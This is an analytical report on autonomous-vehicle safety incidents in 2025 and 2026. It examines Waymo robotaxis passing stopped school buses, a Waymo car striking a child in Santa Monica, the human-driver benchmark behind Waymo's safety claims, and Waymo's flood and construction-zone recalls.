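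His statement is the main evidence that FSD was involved. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reports that the Highway Patrol did not say whether the system had been on throughout, and Digital Trends reported that investigators had not independently confirmed his account. A driver who has injured two police officers also has a motive to blame the car. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on. If he was telling the truth, FSD failed to respond to a brightly marked closure, and the monitoring failed to stop a sleeping man from using it. If FSD was off, the crash shows only the danger of falling asleep at the wheel.

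The other case concerns Tesla's robotaxis, in which an automated driving system is responsible for the speed. On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, which covers about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. Opening the review does not mean that NHTSA accepts the allegation.

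If the allegation is true, it matters even though nobody has been hurt, because a speeding car may be unable to stop for a child who steps out from between parked cars, however good its detector is. The videos might show how fast the robotaxis were going, but not why. The software may have missed the sign, failed to register that the school zone was active at that hour, or had the correct limit and still planned a higher speed. Each fault would need a different fix.

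## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

The evidence that Waymo's robotaxis have broken a traffic law protecting schoolchildren is much stronger than the evidence for the speeding allegation against Tesla's. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off pupils, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. Drivers have to wait because the bus can hide a child who is about to cross. If the child first comes into view five metres ahead, a car with the brakes and delay assumed earlier can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 12 mph. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

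### An old rule and a new forecast

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software had long had a rule to stay out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a Waymo was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

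The software had detected the bus in these cases, since the car slowed or stopped for it. It failed at prediction and planning, so a benchmark for detecting buses would not have revealed the problem. The old rule makes sense for a city bus pulling out from the kerb, but a school bus with its stop arm out isn't about to leave.

The dates below come from Waymo's filing, except for the two steps by NHTSA.

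| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such passes and find the cause |
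| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall for the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall of 3,067 vehicles |

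NHTSA acted because of a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. This may be the first known case in Waymo's filing, since the dates match. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

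Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. The company had decided on the fix in October but did not declare a defect until December, after NHTSA had asked about a recall in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025).

### When an update breaks what worked

Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Regressions are hard to prevent when two parts of a program affect each other. According to Waymo, the priority-vehicle rule had not caused this behaviour before August. The new prediction method may well have been better in most traffic. The failure occurred only when the two were combined, in a situation that cars seldom encounter.

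To find such a fault before release, testers need many encounters with stopped school buses. Suppose an update makes a car wrongly pass one bus in 50. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent test encounters is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 149. Waymo would have to repeat the tests, on the road or in simulation, for every release that could affect how its cars respond to stopped school buses. Road tests in the weeks before 20 August would have provided few such encounters because schools were on summer holiday for much of that time.

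In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the episode undermines Waymo's appeals to its long driving record. He notes that most of those miles were driven on other versions of the software. According to NHTSA, Waymo reached 100 million miles in July 2025, so none of the first 100 million were driven on the August release. The record is still useful evidence about the parts of the software that did not change, but it could not reveal a fault introduced later.

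Updating software is also faster than changing how people drive. Waymo installed the fix on its whole fleet in less than two weeks. But an update can spread a mistake just as fast, so Waymo has to show that each new version still handles the rare hazards that the last one did.

### Nineteen passes in Austin

The Austin school district found most of the known cases because all 519 of its buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, the district counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one case, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

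The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's police chief told WSMV that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed that its November update had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. Waymo says in its recall filing that its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses, but it gives no figures.

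Meeting the demand would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. One critic quoted by The Verge Today said that stopping was "not a heavy lift", but assumed a pause of only 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. Koopman suggested the less disruptive options of keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops at pick-up times or programming them to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. He thought Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from the conditions its cars were allowed to drive in until it could prove that the fault was gone. That would have been reasonable, because Waymo knew about the fault but not yet whether its fix worked.

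Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in a letter that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working, but this was premature because some of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, and the district's letter doesn't give dates for the five passes.

A pass on 1 December is better evidence. Every car had the fix by then, and the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By mid-January the district's count had risen by five in eight weeks, to 24. That is about 0.6 passes a week, well below the autumn rate, although the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays explain part of the drop.

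The recall may also have covered only part of the problem. Waymo's explanation applies to cars that slowed or stopped and then moved off, but Koopman writes that in many of the videos the car did neither. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all. In October, Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of such passes, which suggests that some had happened before.

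Those cases could have a different cause, such as software that failed to recognise the bus's signals. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the apparent aim was to improve how the cars recognised and responded to the signals. Waymo would have had less reason to collect such data if it had been confident that its priority-vehicle rule was the only fault. The district recorded two or three more passes after the test.

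### A remote worker answers "No"

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a robotaxi passing a school bus in a way the November fix was not designed to prevent.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes each way and no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The morning was clear and the road dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

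The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car on its side of the street passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary traffic, and nobody was hurt.

The worker made the immediate mistake. This worker had been asked a direct question about a stationary car, whereas the Cruise workers in 2023 may have had no chance to intervene. The NTSB has not yet said what the worker could see, how long the answer took or whether the video was clear. Four cars driving past may also have made the bus look inactive.

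Waymo had designed its system so that one wrong answer from a remote worker could release a car that had correctly stopped. Remote assistance is supposed to make the car safer when its software is uncertain, but here the car would have done better to ignore it. Wrongly answering "No" may send the car into a child, which is far worse than the traffic delay caused by wrongly answering "Yes". Waymo could therefore require a second person to confirm a "No", or forbid the car to move while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm.

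The prompt also suggests that the software was unsure whether the signals were on, even though the light was good and nothing about the bus was unusual. That would be a weakness in perception, which the remote worker was supposed to correct. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses and what criteria a worker had to apply before letting a car proceed.

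The NTSB is also examining a 14 January incident in which a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus on a route for pupils with special needs. As of December 2026, it has not published a probable cause for either event.

### Are human drivers any better?

Waymo points out that none of these passes led to a collision. It told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past the buses. A Waymo car that fails to stop for the stop arm may still brake for a child in plain view, while a human driver who passes a bus because he is looking at his phone may not see the child.

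A Waymo robotaxi cannot brake for a child it cannot detect, and the law against passing stopped school buses exists largely to protect children whom drivers cannot see. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that these passes are safe. Austin had recorded 24 passes by mid-January, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. By the rule of three, 30 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision in as many as 10% of passes. The true share is probably far lower, but 30 passes are too few to establish that.

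Waymo also argues that human drivers pass stopped school buses, and they do so often. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News, or about one every 13 school days for each bus.

Those totals don't show who passes stopped school buses more often, because there are vastly more human drivers than robotaxis. Koopman roughly compared the rates per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 passes work out to about 12 per 100 cars, while he estimated about one per 100 for human drivers.

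That overstates the gap, since a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles give about 1,000 miles a week for each Waymo car, while a private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 miles a week. If encounters with school buses rise in proportion to mileage, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about threefold. But robotaxis drive many of their extra miles at night or around midday, when few school buses are out, so this adjustment probably overcorrects. Koopman also seems to treat the 7,000 passes by human drivers as one semester's total. If they cover a whole year, his human rate should be about half as high.

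Waymo's cars did worse than the average Austin vehicle that autumn under any of these assumptions, though the estimate is too crude to show by how much. It also covers the months when the cars had the defect, so it can't disprove Waymo's claim about its cars after the fix.

A fair comparison would use the same measure for both:

pass rate = illegal passes / encounters with a stopped school bus.

NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public. No such count seems to exist for human drivers. Stop-arm cameras capture vehicles that fail to stop, so a district's violation count leaves out the drivers who wait. Without both counts, the claim that Waymo's cars are better than people at stopping for school buses remains untested. The district could start by sampling its buses' video and counting every vehicle that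 encounters a stopped bus.

Assistant chief Pickford of Austin's school police said that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second one. By contrast, he told The Texas Tribune, "The Waymos were not learning". The 98% figure is weaker evidence that tickets work than it seems, because if only about 1% of all drivers get a ticket in a semester, 99% of drivers chosen at random would avoid one without having learned anything. Drivers who have been caught once probably meet school buses more often than most, so the ticket may still have some effect. The fall in the yearly number of passes since the district installed cameras is better evidence. Before then, there were 10,000 to 12,000 a year.

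Pickford is right that ticketing a robotaxi does not change how it drives. Waymo has to change the software, and until it does, all 200 robotaxis in the city have the same fault.

Koopman objects to judging robotaxis against the average driver. He thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in every specific situation, even if many people drive badly. One reply is that a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should care about total injuries, which Waymo may reduce even if its cars are worse around buses. But Waymo does not have to choose between reducing total injuries and matching a careful driver around school buses. A careful driver almost never fails to notice a large yellow bus with flashing lights, and stopping for it takes a minute.

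### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query to decide whether Waymo's fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had found came after Waymo completed the fix.

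NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix but keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). News reports still cite 19 passes in Austin, but that figure comes from a letter the school district wrote a year earlier, so it is little help in judging the period after the fix. Waymo's recall filing lists 13 events from before the fix was complete (the 12 citations and the first known case). If NHTSA counted all 13, at least 14 more must have come after the fix to make up a majority. Austin had announced only five new ones by mid-January, so NHTSA probably knows of others.

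The fix may have sharply reduced the rate of passes, even though most of them happened after it. The defective release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, whereas the later period could be up to a year long. Still, the recall depends on whether Waymo removed the defect, and repeated passes are a good reason to doubt that it did. They could also have causes that the recall never addressed, like the wrong answer from Michigan. NHTSA intends to find out whether the passes came from the original defect or from other causes.

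Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Nobody has independently confirmed this, but if true, it is substantial evidence of improvement. April to early November includes about 20 weeks of school. Even at one citation a month, about five would be expected, and the chance of none would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. However, Waymo's cars may have passed stopped buses without being cited. The first known case in 2025 led to no citation, and a pass may go unnoticed in a city without cameras on its buses.

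If both NHTSA and Waymo are right, many of the later passes probably happened between November 2025 and March 2026, and a later software version stopped them. In that case, the update Waymo declared as its remedy would not have solved the problem. NHTSA could then demand a new or wider recall, even if the cars now stop correctly. Waymo has said it will answer the agency's questions and would welcome talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. As of December 2026, NHTSA has not announced a result. Its eight-month target for a recall query ends in July 2027.

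## The child struck by a Waymo car in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The same day, the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, where nobody was hurt. Waymo argues that its software braked sooner in Santa Monica than an attentive person would have. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly before it had to brake.

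### Drop-off on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary page based partly on video from a school security camera and from the car. At about 8:30 am, in clear weather, the Waymo dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the same junction. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo's lane. She went to the front of the vehicle and crossed "at a rapid pace" through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

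The Waymo was coming from the front of the queue, so the Suburban stood between its sensors and the girl. The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight, which means she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. If the 15 mph limit applied to the car's route from the junction, the car either sped up as soon as the zone ended or was already breaking the limit inside it. If it sped up after the zone, it may have been going 17 mph only because it was still accelerating after its turn, not because the software had chosen to drive slowly near a school.

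The only source for the contact speed is Waymo, whose *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives it as "under 6 mph". The NTSB's page does not give a contact speed.

In the document that opened its investigation on 28 January, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the girl had run out from behind a "double parked SUV", but the NTSB places the SUV in a queue of traffic. NHTSA also mentions several double-parked vehicles nearby, which may explain the confusion. The difference affects how much caution the scene called for, because children are likely to get out of cars queuing beside a school at drop-off time.

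Early reports also disagreed about injuries. Police said first responders had reported none, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, while Waymo reported minor injuries to NHTSA. The NTSB said the girl did not need medical transport. Police also said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and its crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

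NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. It stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. That was safer than what Cruise's robotaxi did in 2023, when its software made it pull over while a woman was underneath.

As of December 2026, the NTSB has not published a probable cause, and NHTSA has not announced a result. NHTSA's eight-month target for completing a preliminary evaluation passed in September.

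### The driver behind the 14 mph figure

Waymo says that "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It attributes this figure to "our peer-reviewed model" but has not shown the calculation. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, since energy grows with the square of speed.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links that phrase to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), which introduces two papers by the company's researchers. Their model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict" who always watches the road ahead and is never drowsy or drunk. Waymo acknowledges that no such person exists, so the model sets a higher standard of attention than the average driver meets.

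Its reaction time depends on the situation. Older methods give drivers a fixed value, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue that people react faster when a hazard develops quickly. Their model driver starts with a belief about what will happen next, for example that the road will stay clear, and brakes once enough surprising evidence has overturned it. To apply the model, an analyst marks when the surprising event starts and ends. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and

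response time = *b* + *m* × ramp-up time,

where *b* and *m* are constants fitted to human drivers. A child who runs out from behind an SUV produces a short ramp-up, so the model predicts a quick response.

Engström and colleagues fitted the formula to rear-end crashes and near-crashes between vehicles in SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of everyday driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that Waymo has since used other recordings to cover many more types of conflict. Waymo did not say in its statement which data the prediction for a child on foot was based on.

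Some evidence suggests that the model is fair to human drivers. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a paper on models of this type, cites a finding that a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than real drivers did in near-misses. With the old fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a model driver at 17 mph would travel 11 metres before braking. If the girl came into view any closer than that, this driver would have hit her at full speed, so Waymo's method assumes a more capable driver.

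The model driver also did well in tests. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 emergencies based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. The difference is small, and Waymo's own staff ran the comparison, but a model that avoids 10 of these 16 collisions is a demanding benchmark.

Even so, nobody outside Waymo can check the 14 mph figure. Waymo can make the model stricter or more lenient by choosing its response time, which is much like choosing a percentile of human drivers, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). In its statement, Waymo did not say which setting it used for Santa Monica or whether the model driver tried to swerve, as the model can. The peer reviewers' approval of the method does not cover Waymo's later calculation for this crash.

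A small change in response time would change the impact speed considerably. In the version of the model that Scanlon and colleagues describe, braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². If the robotaxi braked equally hard, it needed 1.9 metres more to slow from 17 to 6 mph than it would have needed to slow to 14 mph. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in a quarter of a second, so the whole advantage that Waymo claims would come from starting to brake a quarter of a second before the model driver. A person who reacted a tenth of a second faster than the model would have hit the girl at between 11 and 12 mph.

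### The speed the model inherits

The comparison leaves out the choice of approach speed. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish collision avoidance, which is emergency braking or swerving just before an impact, from conflict avoidance, which is what a driver does earlier to prevent emergencies, such as obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions". NIEON tests only collision avoidance and copies everything before the emergency from the automated car, so the imaginary human in Santa Monica reached the gap at the Waymo's speed of 17 mph.

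The model can therefore support Waymo's claim that its car reacted well, but it cannot show that 17 mph was a sensible speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school, during drop-off and with children nearby. Safety experts similarly told Axios that avoiding a crash depends on context and judgment as well as quick reactions (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). Waymo's own research supports them. *Benchmarking AV Safety* reports that in an earlier simulation of the Chandler crashes, Waymo's software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down early.

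The stopping-distance formula can illustrate how much a lower speed might have helped, but it can't reconstruct the crash, because neither Waymo's statement nor the NTSB's page gives the girl's distance when she came into view. With the 0.5-second delay and 7 m/s² deceleration used earlier, a car at 17 mph travels 3.8 metres before the brakes act and another 3.6 metres while slowing to 6 mph, so the girl would have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead. A car at 15 mph would have stopped in 6.6 metres, 0.8 metres short of her.

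The table extends the calculation to other speeds and to a human driver. With these brakes, a human delay of 0.8 seconds gives Waymo's figure of 14 mph.

| Approach speed | Contact speed with the robotaxi's delay (0.5 s) | Contact speed with the human's delay (0.8 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 9 mph |
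| 14 mph | stops in time | 5 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

A human driver approaching at 14 mph would have reacted more slowly than the robotaxi but hit the girl slightly more gently. At 13 mph, the human would have stopped in time. In this scene, driving 3 or 4 mph slower makes up for a human's slower reaction.

The same table can also be read in Waymo's favour, since someone driving at the legal limit of 25 mph would have reached the girl before the brakes acted. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. If most drivers pass that queue at 20 or 25 mph, comparing the robotaxi with a human driver who also starts at 17 mph understates how much safer it was than ordinary traffic. Measuring speeds on 24th Street at 8:30 on school mornings would show how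 fast most drivers go.

The result for 15 mph does not depend on the delay or deceleration assumed. With constant braking, the distance to slow from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, and the distance to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15² = 225. If both cars brake equally hard, the slower car therefore needs less distance, and it also travels less far during any delay. Gradual braking doesn't change the conclusion, provided both cars brake in the same way. The slower car would also have arrived later, and since the girl had nearly cleared the right-hand side of the Waymo, she might have been out of its path by then.

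Two other assumptions matter more. One is Waymo's figure for the contact speed. If the robotaxi actually hit the girl at 10 mph, she must have appeared closer to it, and a car at 15 mph would still have hit her at about 2 mph. The other is where she appeared. If she had come into view five metres ahead, a car at 15 mph would have hit her at about 10 mph, and only a car travelling at about 12 mph or less could have stopped. Choosing a low enough speed is easy after a crash, when everyone knows where the child was, so a fair judgment of the software should be based on what speed it should have chosen given what it could observe beforehand.

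### Slowing down for people who may be hidden

A planner can make that choice without knowing whether anyone is there. The software can work out which parts of the street its sensors cannot see, such as the gap behind the Suburban. In the most cautious approach, the planner assumes that a pedestrian is waiting just inside every hidden area beside its path and could run out at any moment. It then works out *d*, the distance ahead at which such a person would first come into view, and solves the stopping-distance formula for speed:

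*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With the same brakes and delay, the limit is about 20 mph if a person could appear ten metres ahead, but 9 mph if they could appear three metres ahead. The planner recalculates the limit as the car moves and its view into each gap changes.

Driving farther from the queue also helps. Each extra metre between the car and the queue adds a third of a second to the time a child running at 3 m/s takes to reach the car's path. A car at 17 mph covers 2.5 metres in that time. The wider gap also lets the sensors see farther behind the SUV. A narrow street may not have room for this, and then lower speed is the only option.

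Scanlon and colleagues describe a similar, established proposal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It dates from 2017 and is a set of mathematical constraints meant to keep a car out of situations where it can no longer avoid a collision.

Almost any parked car could hide a child, so a robotaxi that assumed the worst would crawl down most residential streets. A planner can instead estimate the probability that someone will emerge, multiply it by the harm an impact would do at each possible speed, and weigh the result against the delay from slowing down. The circumstances that NHTSA lists would all raise that probability. The software can determine two of them, the nearby school and the time of day, from a map and a clock, without having to detect anything.

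Such a planner depends on accurate probabilities, and data on children who run into the road are scarce. If it underestimates the chance that a child will run out, the car will pass every gap a little too fast. A fixed low speed near schools at drop-off is cruder but doesn't depend on that estimate.

How much time a car loses by slowing down depends on where it does so. Passing a queue of five vehicles, about 35 metres long, takes about two seconds more at 12 mph than at 17. But a kilometre of street lined with parked cars takes a minute and a half at 25 mph and just over three minutes at 12.

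The effect on traffic flow is smaller than the effect on journey times. If each car takes up seven metres of road and leaves a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car in front, a car passes every 1.5 + 7/*v* seconds, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. One lane can then carry about 1,700 cars an hour at 25 mph and about 1,280 at 12 mph, a loss of about a quarter. Few school streets carry that much traffic, so the slowdown would mainly affect the robotaxi's passengers and the drivers behind, some of whom might overtake dangerously.

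A rule confined to school streets at drop-off and pick-up would avoid most of these drawbacks, and NHTSA is asking about those places and times. The Austin school district has gone much further and demanded that Waymo stop driving at those hours, and Atlanta's schools have made a similar request, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Such a pause would prevent a crash like the one in Santa Monica, but if parents then drove their children to school instead, human drivers with slower reactions would replace some of the robotaxis in the queue.

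Waymo now has a model that might help answer NHTSA's question. It developed the model, called ReD (Reference Driver), with the Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research. While NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, ReD also simulates how a driver handles uncertainty about other people's intentions and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo (2026) adds that ReD can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency altogether.

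If that holds for pedestrians who are still out of sight, Waymo could test ReD in the conditions on 24th Street at 8:30 a.m., without presetting its speed past the queue, and publish the result. The June 2026 announcement of ReD doesn't mention such a test. Outside researchers could also attempt one, since Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, but they would need precise data on how the girl and the vehicles moved.

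## Flooded roads and closed construction zones: two Waymo recalls of 2026

On 20 April 2026, three months after a large SUV hid the girl from Waymo's sensors in Santa Monica, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Nothing hid the water from its sensors. The software detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek.

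### Slowing without stopping

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. According to the filing, on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The perception system therefore worked at least partly, but the planning system produced the wrong response.

Waymo left the field for the cause blank. One difficulty is that a sensor looking along a road detects the water's surface, which looks much the same whether the water is five centimetres deep or fifty. Stopping for every large puddle would also be a form of phantom braking. A Waymo car in Austin was too cautious in early May, blocking traffic at a patch of water while, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane got through easily (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

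The two mistakes are not equally costly. Let *p* be the probability that the water is impassable, and suppose that driving into impassable water is *R* times as harmful as stopping needlessly. Stopping is then the better choice whenever *p* × *R* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

If *R* is 100, the car should stop when the probability exceeds about 1%. A planner that keeps driving after detecting "potentially untraversable" water must be using a much higher threshold, or none.

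### Keeping cars away from the water

On the day of the flood, Waymo added weather restrictions and changed its cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This interim remedy did not fix the faulty behaviour, so a car that still met a flood could drive into it. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required the company to submit an amended report.

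A company can impose such limits on a whole fleet within hours, without collecting data or retraining anything. But they only work if the company knows about the danger before the car reaches it. On 20 May, a cloudburst flooded Atlanta and trapped an empty Waymo car. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that the water had risen before the National Weather Service issued any alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

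A passenger in Atlanta that day, a videographer for the local newspaper, got stuck three times in one ride. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her car drove into one flooded road at normal speed. If she judged the speed correctly, the car's failure to slow is a different fault from the one in the recall. Under a bridge, the car took the lane with more water. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

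By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Passenger service in San Antonio resumed in September. By then, Waymo had made its weather alerts faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and steer around it, CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports. When a storm hit San Francisco on 18 November, one car still blocked a flooded junction and another stalled elsewhere, although Waymo had already reduced its fleet (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Waymo has declared a final remedy for the flood recall.

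### Past the cones

The second recall concerns freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered them. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones that separated them from open lanes.

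Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Swerving away from a slow lorry into an empty lane is usually a good choice, but the lane may be empty because people are working farther along it. One passenger wrote that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

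Waymo again stopped freeway driving first, but this time it followed with a repair. Between 16 and 29 June, it updated the software on all its driverless cars to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it may be inside one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the June software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. That is 11 cases in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The comparison is rough, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period and the spring list may be incomplete. The cases also cluster, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. All 13 spring cases fell on three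 days. We cannot tell from these counts whether the June software lowered the risk per closure.

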